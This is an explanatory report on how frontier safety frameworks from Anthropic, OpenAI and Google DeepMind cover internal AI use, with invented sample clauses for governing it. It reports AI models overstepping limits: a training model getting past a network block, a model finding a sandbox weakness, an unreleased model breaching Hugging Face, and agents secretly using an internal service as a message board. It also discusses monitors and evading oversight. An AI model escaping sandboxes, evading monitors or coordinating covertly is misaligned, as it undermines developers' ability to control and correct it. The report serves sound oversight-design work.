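# Internal AI use in frontier safety frameworks: a separate tier or additions to existing safety levels

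## How frontier safety frameworks work and where internal use falls

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides whether to proceed with a model. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of these frameworks.

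Most of these policies focus on a few extreme dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Developers wrote many of their rules around public release. But their own staff use a new model first, and may work with it for weeks or months before anyone outside does.

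### From threshold to decision

The developer first describes a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical threshold, which a model reaches when it can give novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021.

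The developer then tests the model. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can add slower methods, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

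If it has, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and measure how well those safeguards work. The advisory group then recommends that the company deploy the model, test the safeguards further, or strengthen them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself bar a developer from deploying a model or training it further. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the logic as "if-then" and distinguishes two thresholds. The first concerns what the model could do without additional safeguards. The second concerns the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it determines whether the developer may proceed.

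METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Conditions for halting development matter for internal use because withholding a release doesn't restrict a model that stays inside the company.

### Three vocabularies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of capability and called the mitigations required at each level AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The capability thresholds that require these mitigations have separate names. For example, CBRN-3 in version 2.2 describes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic changed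 the policy substantially with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and it had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Level (CCL) for the ability itself. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody took measures against it. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas for risks that are significant but not severe.

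OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model creates new routes that have no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is deployed and while a Critical model is still being developed. These definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

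The mismatch in vocabulary can confuse drafters. Adding an internal-use rule "to ASL-3" would mean adding to a set of safeguards, while adding one "to the High threshold" would mean attaching a new consequence to an ability. The resulting rules may read much the same, but only the second phrase identifies the trigger.

### Security safeguards and deployment safeguards

Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and leaks. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model, or what the model can do, while it is in use. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its activity, banning accounts and restricting its access to tools. A developer needs both kinds because, as Google DeepMind points out, a thief with the weights may be able to remove the protections trained into them.

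A framework's safeguard table matches each threshold to both kinds of safeguard. For the novice-weapons threshold described above, OpenAI's table lists High-standard security controls and High-standard protection against misuse. Google DeepMind lists only a recommended security level beside each CCL. These levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND and run from 2+, for help with weapons or cyberattacks, to 4, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams of AI capability researchers. For deployment safeguards, Google DeepMind relies on a common procedure of assessment and review.

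In OpenAI's weapons row, security controls must be in place during development and misuse protection before external deployment. This order makes sense for harms caused by outsiders, who can try to steal a model during development but cannot misuse it until they have access. It makes much less sense for harms caused by the model's own actions or by an employee, since both are present from the first day of internal work. To address this, OpenAI has written some exceptions for large-scale internal deployment at one cyber threshold, and Google DeepMind has written some for internal deployment that it considers high-risk.

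### What a release trigger misses

Internal use means any running of a model inside the developer, including training runs, tests and practical work. Internal deployment is the part of internal use in which staff or AI agents use the model for practical work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, usually with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly separates research in isolated environments from internal deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the other.

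A model can be in internal use for weeks before a release rule applies to it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive cyber skills. Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

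Anthropic's dates support this. According to its *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the model, an early version became available to staff on 24 February, the same day version 3.0 of the RSP appeared. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April. Those 42 days exclude the training before 24 February and a 24-hour alignment review, which checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended. It was the first such review Anthropic had held before wide internal use, and it held the review because it feared the model might damage internal infrastructure.

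Besides testing the model in those weeks, staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes this use across research, model training and security, some of it without frequent human interaction. The review beforehand missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later, monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. An assessment timed for release would have examined the improved final version, after those incidents had happened.

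Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models, so the episode is evidence about timing more than about harm. It also shows a second weakness in release triggers, because a duty triggered by general release would never have applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners and says its decision against general availability did not stem from RSP requirements. Danger can also arise before a model is put to practical work, as it did in July 2026 when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

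*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the same gap in public law to three assumptions that regulators took from product safety: development and deployment are separate phases, risk comes mainly from external use, and oversight begins when a product enters the market. This explanation also seems to apply to any company policy that schedules its main assessment before external release, as Google DeepMind's does (alongside checks at other points in development).

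### Two designs for the missing rules

A developer that wants to close the gap can write the rules in two ways. In the extended-level design, it adds internal-use requirements to the capability levels that its framework already has. In the separate-tier design, internal use gets a tier of its own, with its own thresholds and obligations. The two sample clauses below are invented, and neither comes from a published framework. The first follows the extended-level design:

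> A model reaches Cyber Level 3 when it can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The developer must then (a) keep the weights under Security Standard 3; (b) apply Misuse Standard 3 before external release; and (c) before internal deployment, cut the model off from production systems and monitor every session in which it acts as an agent.

A clause in the separate-tier design might read:

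> A model enters Internal Tier 1 when it can finish, unaided, most software tasks that take one of the developer's engineers a full day, whatever its level elsewhere in this framework. Before internal deployment, the Chief Safety Officer must approve a safety case for the model. The developer must monitor every session in which the model acts as an agent and renew the approval every three months.

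(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a model is acceptably safe.)

Both clauses require monitoring, and either could be made stricter or looser, but they have different triggers. For example, if a model writes software very well but cannot break into well-defended systems, Cyber Level 3 lets staff use it immediately with no special requirements, while Internal Tier 1 requires an approved safety case first.

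A defender of the extended-level design could respond by also attaching an internal-use requirement to the AI R&D threshold, which is defined by how far a model can automate or speed up AI research and development. This works only if the threshold is low enough. Anthropic's was set at compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross it. An internal-use rule tied only to that threshold would not have covered six weeks of heavy internal work. A requirement added to an existing threshold applies only once a model reaches that threshold, and whoever set it may have had other dangers in mind.

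Few writers have compared the two designs directly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* comes closest to the extended-level view. It argues that internal deployment should trigger the same security and safety requirements that developers already implement for comparable external products, but it focuses on regulation and does not compare this approach with a separate tier.

Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview gives some support for a separate tier, although Anthropic does not draw this conclusion itself. The company writes that how likely a misaligned model is to cause harm depends on how it is used as well as on its capabilities. It considers serious harm very unlikely when a model cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review everything it produces. It expects greater danger when models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. A new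 tier could measure that difference, which a threshold written for outside misuse does not, but it would require new tests and a second classification for every model.

### Three tests for a draft

The first test of a draft in either design is whether people can tell what applies to them. For example, an engineer who wants a fresh checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in training) to review code this afternoon should be able to read the framework and know her duties. The word "deploy" alone may leave her unsure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Both sample clauses rely on the phrase "internal deployment", so both need a definition that makes clear whether an afternoon's trial on real code is a test or practical work.

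The next test is whether anyone can avoid a duty without breaking a rule. A team might label months of practical work "evaluation", or put off the measurement that would show a model has crossed a threshold. Internal Tier 1 allows this kind of avoidance because it refers to "most software tasks", and the choice of tasks largely determines the result.

Finally, the rules have to fit the safeguard table. Cyber Level 3 includes both an internal-use requirement and a security standard, and the same finding about the model triggers both. Internal Tier 1 has no security standard. A model could enter that tier while still below every level that requires protection for its weights, and the developer would be monitoring every agent session of a model that a thief could easily copy. The drafter has to write a security standard into the tier or name the existing one that applies.

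## Deciding which internal uses the rules cover

Both sample clauses impose duties "before internal deployment", so a drafter should define internal deployment before choosing a design. A definition that is too narrow exempts dangerous work from these duties, while one that is too broad makes staff get approval for harmless work, and they will look for ways round the rule.

The risk of internal use depends mainly on how many people or agents use the model, what systems it can reach, how much it does without a person's approval, and how long it runs. These don't always rise together, so a definition based on only one of them tends to include or leave out the wrong uses.

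### Four kinds of internal use

Training and evaluation runs can be risky even though they often have no ordinary users. The model may not have finished its safety training, and during training it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one. Research runs can also be larger than anything the public gets. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

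Developers rely on isolation to keep such runs safe, but it can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past a network block and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. A definition that leaves out training would therefore cover less than at least one developer now recommends.

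In a trial by a small team, the model does real tasks for a few people. Having few users makes supervision easier but doesn't limit what the model can do in one session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused its use after the model worked around access restrictions in ways that existing evaluations had not revealed. In one case the model took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. OpenAI presents this as a lesson from internal use, although it happened during an evaluation, so even the developer's account does not clearly separate internal use from evaluation.

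In everyday staff use, many more people use the model, and it usually has much more access. According to 日本時事新聞, a model that OpenAI moves out of its research sandbox for staff to use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. A person is normally present to review the work, and OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding tool to turn on an automatic check that sends risky actions back to them. The number of staff matters most for the risk of misuse by an insider. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against this risk at its current misuse levels.

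This kind of use can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, an engineer who once approved each edit may now read only the result. OpenAI's researchers have been giving coding agents longer and more complex tasks, and used agents more across the stages of AI research between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

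The remaining kind of use is running large numbers of agents with access to tools, code or research systems. One person can start thousands of them, and nobody can read most of what they do. The agents may also affect one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate used an internal software service as a message board. The type of work can also increase the risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* singles out "privileged application", the use of internal models for high-value work such as automating AI research. A fault introduced during that research could carry over into the next model.

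Even for agents, the number running is a poor guide to risk by itself. Ten thousand agents working on a theorem in a properly sealed environment may be less dangerous than one agent that can edit the code of the company's monitoring system.

### What "large-scale internal deployment" means

OpenAI's safeguard table requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High cyber capability threshold. Neither the table nor the section on which systems the framework covers gives a number for "large-scale". That section includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier, but it gives no number for "significant" either. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

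Another reason for concern in the table has little to do with scale. OpenAI fears that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which would weaken its ability to track every other risk. One copy might be enough. The trial of the long-running model would probably not count as "large-scale" on any ordinary reading, but OpenAI found the model's behaviour serious enough to stop it.

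Google DeepMind used almost the same words in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. For models at its AI R&D thresholds, it required deployment safeguards for external deployment and "large scale internal deployment", but not for further development. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of that version, explained that large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk and extended safety case reviews to them. Neither document gave a figure for "large scale".

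In April 2026 Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". Its new glossary defines high-risk internal deployment by "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is an improvement because the rule now covers even three people who let a model rebuild the company's security systems, without covering thousands who use it to draft emails. But someone has to recognise in advance that a use could enable a severe threat scenario. The definition also refers to releases "restricted to Google employees", which leaves it unclear whether an agent started by another agent counts, and the exemption for further development remains.

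There is a case for leaving the size open, because any fixed number will soon be outdated as agents become cheaper, and a team can stay just below it. A committee can consider the whole situation. But without a number, engineers have to judge when to ask the committee. Drafters can make this easier by including a criterion that engineers can check themselves.

### Users, agents, compute or privileges

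The table below illustrates five possible measures. The limits are invented, but each measure would produce the same kinds of errors at other limits.

| Rule applies to | Harmless work it would cover | Dangerous work it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 staff users | Staff asking about the travel policy | One engineer who starts 5,000 agents |
| More than 1,000 agents at once | A sealed run on mathematics problems | 50 agents editing training code for a month |
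| More than 1% of the company's daily compute | A long job that labels images | One agent with an administrator's password |
| Access to any system on a list | An agent that corrects typos in shared code | A model that breaks out of a sealed environment |
| Every use of a model | A five-minute test with ten questions | None on paper |

Counting how many agents run at once leaves out how long they run. The 50 agents in the table use 36,000 agent-hours in a 30-day month (50 × 24 × 30), while 1,000 agents that finish within an hour use at most 1,000. Agent-hours reflect both the number of agents and their running time, so they are the better unit if a drafter wants a measure of size.

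Compute is an attractive criterion because companies already measure it and AI law includes compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet legal requirements, depends on such thresholds, whereas its Preparedness Framework does not. But the threshold in the EU's AI Act measures the compute used to train a model, which reveals little about how staff later use it. A limit on the compute used to run the model would be more relevant to internal use, though it would still treat an agent with dangerous permissions as minor if the agent used little compute.

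Covering every use avoids these gaps. A framework document hosted by METR (2025) is similarly broad and addresses systemic risks from frontier models "that we develop, make available on the market, or use". Such wording suits a general statement of scope. But if every use it covers needed a senior officer's approval, that officer would receive far too many requests, and people would soon sign them without reading them.

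Privileges are the best starting point. Someone has to grant a model access to a code repository or a network, so the rule can apply at that point, and there is usually a record to check afterwards. A rule based on privileges can miss access that a model gets for itself, and the September incident shows that drafters cannot dismiss this problem. Limits on unsupervised time and on agent-hours can cover part of that gap.

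### A sample definition

The following definition is invented, and its numbers are placeholders:

> "Covered internal use" means that the developer runs a model, or any checkpoint of it, and at least one of these conditions holds: (a) the model can reach anything outside a sealed environment, such as the internet, staff messages, shared code, or systems that train or monitor models; (b) the model can act with tools for more than 30 minutes without a person's approval; or (c) agents based on the model run for more than 1,000 agent-hours in a week. This definition applies whether staff call the work training, evaluation, a trial or deployment. Use by outsiders counts if it takes place on the developer's premises and under its supervision. Any other use by outsiders is external deployment, which does not end the developer's duties for its own use.

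The definition leaves out capability because each design already has its own capability threshold. Either sample clause could use "covered internal use" in place of "internal deployment".

The half-hour limit is shorter than the hour that OpenAI's long-running model needed to find a weakness in its sandbox. A stronger model may need less time, so the developer would have to review that limit. The agent-hour limit covers large groups of short-lived agents. For example, 6,000 agents that run for 20 minutes each stay under the half-hour limit but use 2,000 agent-hours in total.

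These conditions cover most reinforcement learning runs in which a model uses tools, and some developers will object that this is too broad. OpenAI already has a comparably broad trigger. It gives every research task an identifier and requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent, according to a Russian press report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This suggests that a developer can run such a system, though it doesn't show how carefully anyone reads the justifications. A drafter can reduce the burden by allowing one approval to cover a class of similar runs.

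### Four borderline cases

The sample definition covers an evaluation with internet access, whatever the team calls the work. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the team could plausibly treat the evaluation as further development, and under OpenAI's, it could say that a single evaluation is not large-scale. If the team replaces the internet with a saved copy of some web pages inside a sealed environment, the access condition no longer applies, but the time limit still does. A long unattended evaluation therefore keeps its safeguards, which matters if the seal is weaker than the team believes and the model has access that nobody meant to give it.

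Any definition based on headcount misses a three-person trial. The sample definition covers the trial if the three people let the model work in shared code, but not if they only ask it questions in a chat window. This leaves a gap because one of them could paste the model's code into a production system by hand. Closing the gap would mean covering nearly every conversation with a model that can program, so it may be better to handle it through the existing review of code written by people.

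If a three-person trial needs the same approval as a company-wide launch, the team may skip it, and the developer would lose evidence that tests may not provide. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use revealed failures its tests had missed. A better rule would cover small trials but require less of them, for example monitoring and a named person who can stop the work.

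If a partner company's staff get early access to the model from their own offices, the sample treats this as external deployment. Google DeepMind does too, but it counts small, private releases as low-risk. It may skip its usual assessment of dangerous capabilities for these releases if the responsible body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. Strict rules for internal use and strict rules for general release could therefore both fail to cover the partner's access. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework had a middle category, "limited release", and Meta has since followed that framework with one under a new title. A drafter who excludes partners from the internal rules should check that the external rules begin with the first outside user.

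Outsiders who work inside the company are harder to classify. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, the group that produced *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The assessors may receive unreleased models, checkpoints and source code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on site. *AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, that definition would exclude a model as soon as one assessor had access to it. The last sentence of the sample avoids this by treating the assessors' work as internal use.

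Researchers may want to let an unfinished checkpoint run experiments while its training continues. The sample covers this use once the checkpoint has access to research systems, but does not cover a colleague who only studies the checkpoint's internal calculations in a sealed environment. Google DeepMind also treats checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

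That still leaves the checkpoint's capability level unknown. Google DeepMind typically checks for new capabilities when a round of post-training ends, which may be after the researchers have started work. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for assessment during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Both designs base duties on capability, so the duties could fail to apply to an untested checkpoint even though the definition of use covers it. A drafter can add a default rule that treats an untested checkpoint as having the highest level that any earlier checkpoint from the same run reached, or the level that the developer forecasts for it, whichever is higher. This rule will impose unnecessary duties on some weak checkpoints, but the team can remove those duties by running the test.

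## Adding internal-use requirements to existing capability levels

The extended-level design keeps a framework's existing thresholds and attaches internal-use requirements to some of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each done this for only part of their frameworks. Drafters must decide which levels matter for internal use, what condition the developer must meet before internal deployment, what evidence will show it has done so, and who approves.

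### Drafting the requirement

Most thresholds describe what a model could do for an outsider, so deciding which levels need internal-use requirements means asking what could go wrong at each one before outsiders have access. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could act against its instructions. Security safeguards already address theft at most levels. The model's own actions are the larger worry at cyber and AI R&D levels. A model that can break into computer systems may be able to escape its sandbox, and a model that does AI research may work on the code that will train and monitor its successors. At a biological weapons level, deliberate misuse by an employee is the more plausible danger.

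The condition specifies which safeguards the developer needs, for which uses, and by when. The timing is easy to leave unclear. OpenAI's biology row requires misuse protection "before" external deployment, but its cyber row requires safeguards "for" external deployment and "for" large-scale internal deployment. Someone who reads only the cyber row cannot tell whether the safeguards must be ready when deployment begins. OpenAI says elsewhere that High models need safeguards before it deploys them, which probably settles the question, but using "before" in every row would be simpler.

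The condition should also cover safeguards that fail later. OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review its safeguards if they don't seem to be working, but that promise doesn't require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

For evidence, a drafter can adapt OpenAI's Safeguards Report, in which staff record how they matched safeguards to possible harms, estimate the remaining risk and note any limits in the information. The process needs one change for internal use, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the risk that other companies' models already create. This makes sense for a public release, which adds little danger if an equally capable model with weaker protection is already available. But a competitor's release doesn't make a developer's own agents less likely to damage its code. Google DeepMind lists the availability of similar models as a factor when it assesses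 misuse, but at its AI R&D thresholds it instead lists the model's propensity to misbehave.

The approver should be a named person or body. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell who decides. OpenAI is clearer because it says the chief executive or a delegate decides based on the advisory group's recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. But OpenAI also says its leadership can decide without the advisory group. This is a bigger weakness for internal deployment than for a release, because without a public launch people are less likely to notice that the recommendation is missing. A written record would help. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to some limits, and a drafter could give them the same right for internal approvals.

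Suppose a framework has an AI R&D Level 2 that so far requires only protection for the weights. The drafter might add the following text, which is invented and uses the earlier definition of covered internal use:

> Before any covered internal use of a model at AI R&D Level 2, the developer must set up a monitor that checks every action the model takes with tools. The Head of Research must submit a report showing that the monitor caught at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers planted. The Chief Safety Officer must approve the use in writing. If the monitor stops working, staff must stop the use until the Chief Safety Officer approves it again.

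The 95 is a placeholder, but including some figure lets the research team and the approver know in advance what counts as a failure.

### OpenAI's requirements in each category

OpenAI requires High-standard security controls at the High threshold in all three of its categories. The other requirements differ a lot between categories.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices. At this threshold, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before external deployment but adds no requirement for internal deployment. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

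In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At this level, OpenAI requires misuse protection for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. This is the only row of the table with an explicit internal deployment requirement. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI includes its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

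In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI requires only security controls at this level, which is surprising because a developer uses this ability mainly inside the company. OpenAI explains that by this stage it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security required for Critical, the level at which a model can fully automate AI research. This company goal places no condition on how staff use a High model.

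The misalignment safeguards in the cyber row would suit internal use in any category. OpenAI must show that it has addressed every plausible known route to severe harm, using one or more of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- The model consistently acts on human values, even in new situations.
- The model reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring systems detect harmful actions and prevent them.
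- The system's design denies the model the access it would need.

OpenAI also suggests testing these claims by training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitors catch it. Testers can also build weaker versions of the security controls. If the model gets past those, that would be an early warning that the real ones might fail.

In every category, reaching Critical means OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. These must work against malicious insiders, outsiders and the model itself. But halting development doesn't clearly stop staff from using the existing model. The passage's heading mentions "internal use", but its text sets duties only for development. If the rule is meant to cover internal use too, "halt further development and internal deployment" would be clearer.

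Two other passages could widen the internal duties. One requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High model, and the other gives examples of covered deployments that include some agents OpenAI deploys only internally. Together, they might require safeguards before internal deployment in all three categories. However, the table would then have little reason to mention large-scale internal deployment only for cyber, so the narrower reading seems more likely.

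The other passage concerns long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm without human direction. OpenAI lists this as a research category, meaning it is still studying the risk. Its "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical in any category. OpenAI says it will later decide how this ability should affect governance, including milestones for internal deployment.

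OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version of the framework by late November 2026, although it had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to develop the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI said that by November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The April 2025 table requires much less than this, so it is a poor guide to the company's current practice. The table also would not prevent OpenAI from dropping the extra monitoring.

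### Google DeepMind's move from large-scale to high-risk use

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its AI R&D thresholds. The developers of the safeguards test them and set out the results in a safety case, which the governance function must find adequate before deployment begins. The company said it covered internal use because models with these abilities may be better at undermining human control, and because their usefulness may encourage people to deploy them more widely and with more risk.

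Version 3.0 also had a separate section on misalignment with two levels. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor for high-stakes internal deployments at the lower level and only further research at the higher one. It called the whole section illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk, so neither level required the company to do anything.

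In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind merged this section with the AI R&D domain. It also made the lower misalignment level a Tracked Capability Level, its new threshold for risks that are significant but not severe. The definition of the ability barely changed, but Google DeepMind must now periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk of any model at this level, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. The governance function must accept that risk before such a deployment begins, and if the risk is too great, the company must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Only models at a Critical Capability Level also need a safety case.

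Version 3.1 improves on version 3.0 by adding a binding requirement for internal deployment of models that could evade basic oversight but have not reached an AI R&D threshold.

Version 3.1 still has two weaknesses. First, Google DeepMind can accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for harm. But a model reaches this level because it can evade basic oversight, so evidence about its propensities may be less reliable than usual. Second, Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the higher misalignment level, so if monitoring stopped working on a model below the AI R&D thresholds, no further threshold would require a stronger response.

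The other new Tracked Capability Level is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. It adds a review before external deployment but not before internal deployment.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. In September, Rijo (2026) reported on the tracked levels and the higher security level, both part of version 3.1, in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

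### Risk domains without an internal deployment rule

The table below compares the two frameworks for a model at OpenAI's High threshold or at one of Google DeepMind's levels. "Security only" means the framework requires the developer to protect the weights but has no explicit rule about deployment safeguards for internal use.

| Risk domain | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
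| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Security only | Security only at the critical level; no internal deployment rule at the tracked level |
| Cyberattacks | Security, plus misalignment safeguards if internal deployment is large-scale | Security only |
| AI research and development | Security only | Security, plus a reviewed safety case if internal deployment is high-risk |
| Stealth and evasion of oversight | No threshold; a possible misalignment report | Adequate security, plus a reviewed risk assessment if internal deployment is high-risk |
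| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Security only |

OpenAI has an internal deployment rule for models that are good at hacking but not for models that are good at AI research, and Google DeepMind has nearly the reverse. Both abilities can be dangerous when a model is used inside the company that developed it, and neither company explains why it omits one of them. A drafter who copied either framework would therefore have no internal deployment rule for one of the two abilities.

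A model might reach the cyber threshold without reaching the stealth level, and Google DeepMind's framework would then require nothing before internal deployment beyond protecting the model's weights. Google DeepMind could reply that a model able to escape its controls would probably also reach the stealth level, which has a rule for internal deployment. This is plausible for a model that hides what it is doing, but a model can also break into a system without stealth because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

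The exemption for misuse domains has become more explicit. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that deployment safeguards for misuse applied only to external deployment, "not further development". Version 3.1 added internal deployment to the exemption and raised the recommended security level for these domains from 2 to 2+, which may include insider-risk teams and background checks. These measures make it harder for an employee to steal or alter a model, but they do less to prevent misuse by an employee who already has permission to use it.

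An employee might also have access to a more dangerous version of a model than the public gets. OpenAI tests a low-refusal version, and anyone inside the company who could use it would get the help with biological weapons that the released version refuses to give. OpenAI's security controls reduce this risk by requiring strict limits on access to High models. A drafter could add a sentence requiring a named custodian for every low-refusal version and a record of each use.

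Manipulation may also need an internal-use requirement. Google DeepMind's threshold describes a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. If staff must approve such a model's actions, it might persuade them to approve something harmful. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory, so a full safety case may be too much to require for now. A drafter could instead require approval from someone who has not been talking to the model.

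### Stein-Perlman's criticism of OpenAI's standards

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, reviewed version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment, since the previous version had only one sentence on alignment. He also approved of its covering agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. But he concluded that the framework was too vague to be much of a commitment.

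Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about the High standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He points out that this wording could describe the right standard at any level of danger. The framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model passes.

OpenAI could reply that the detail belongs in its reports. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to meet. No single figure would suit both a monitor and a sandbox, and a figure written in 2025 might be useless a year later. This is a reasonable defence of leaving numbers out of the framework, but outsiders have little to check when the company sets its own threshold for each deployment. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish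 its findings with each frontier model release, so the public might never see the threshold for a model used only internally. Drafters can keep the flexibility and still require staff to set the threshold before they run the test.

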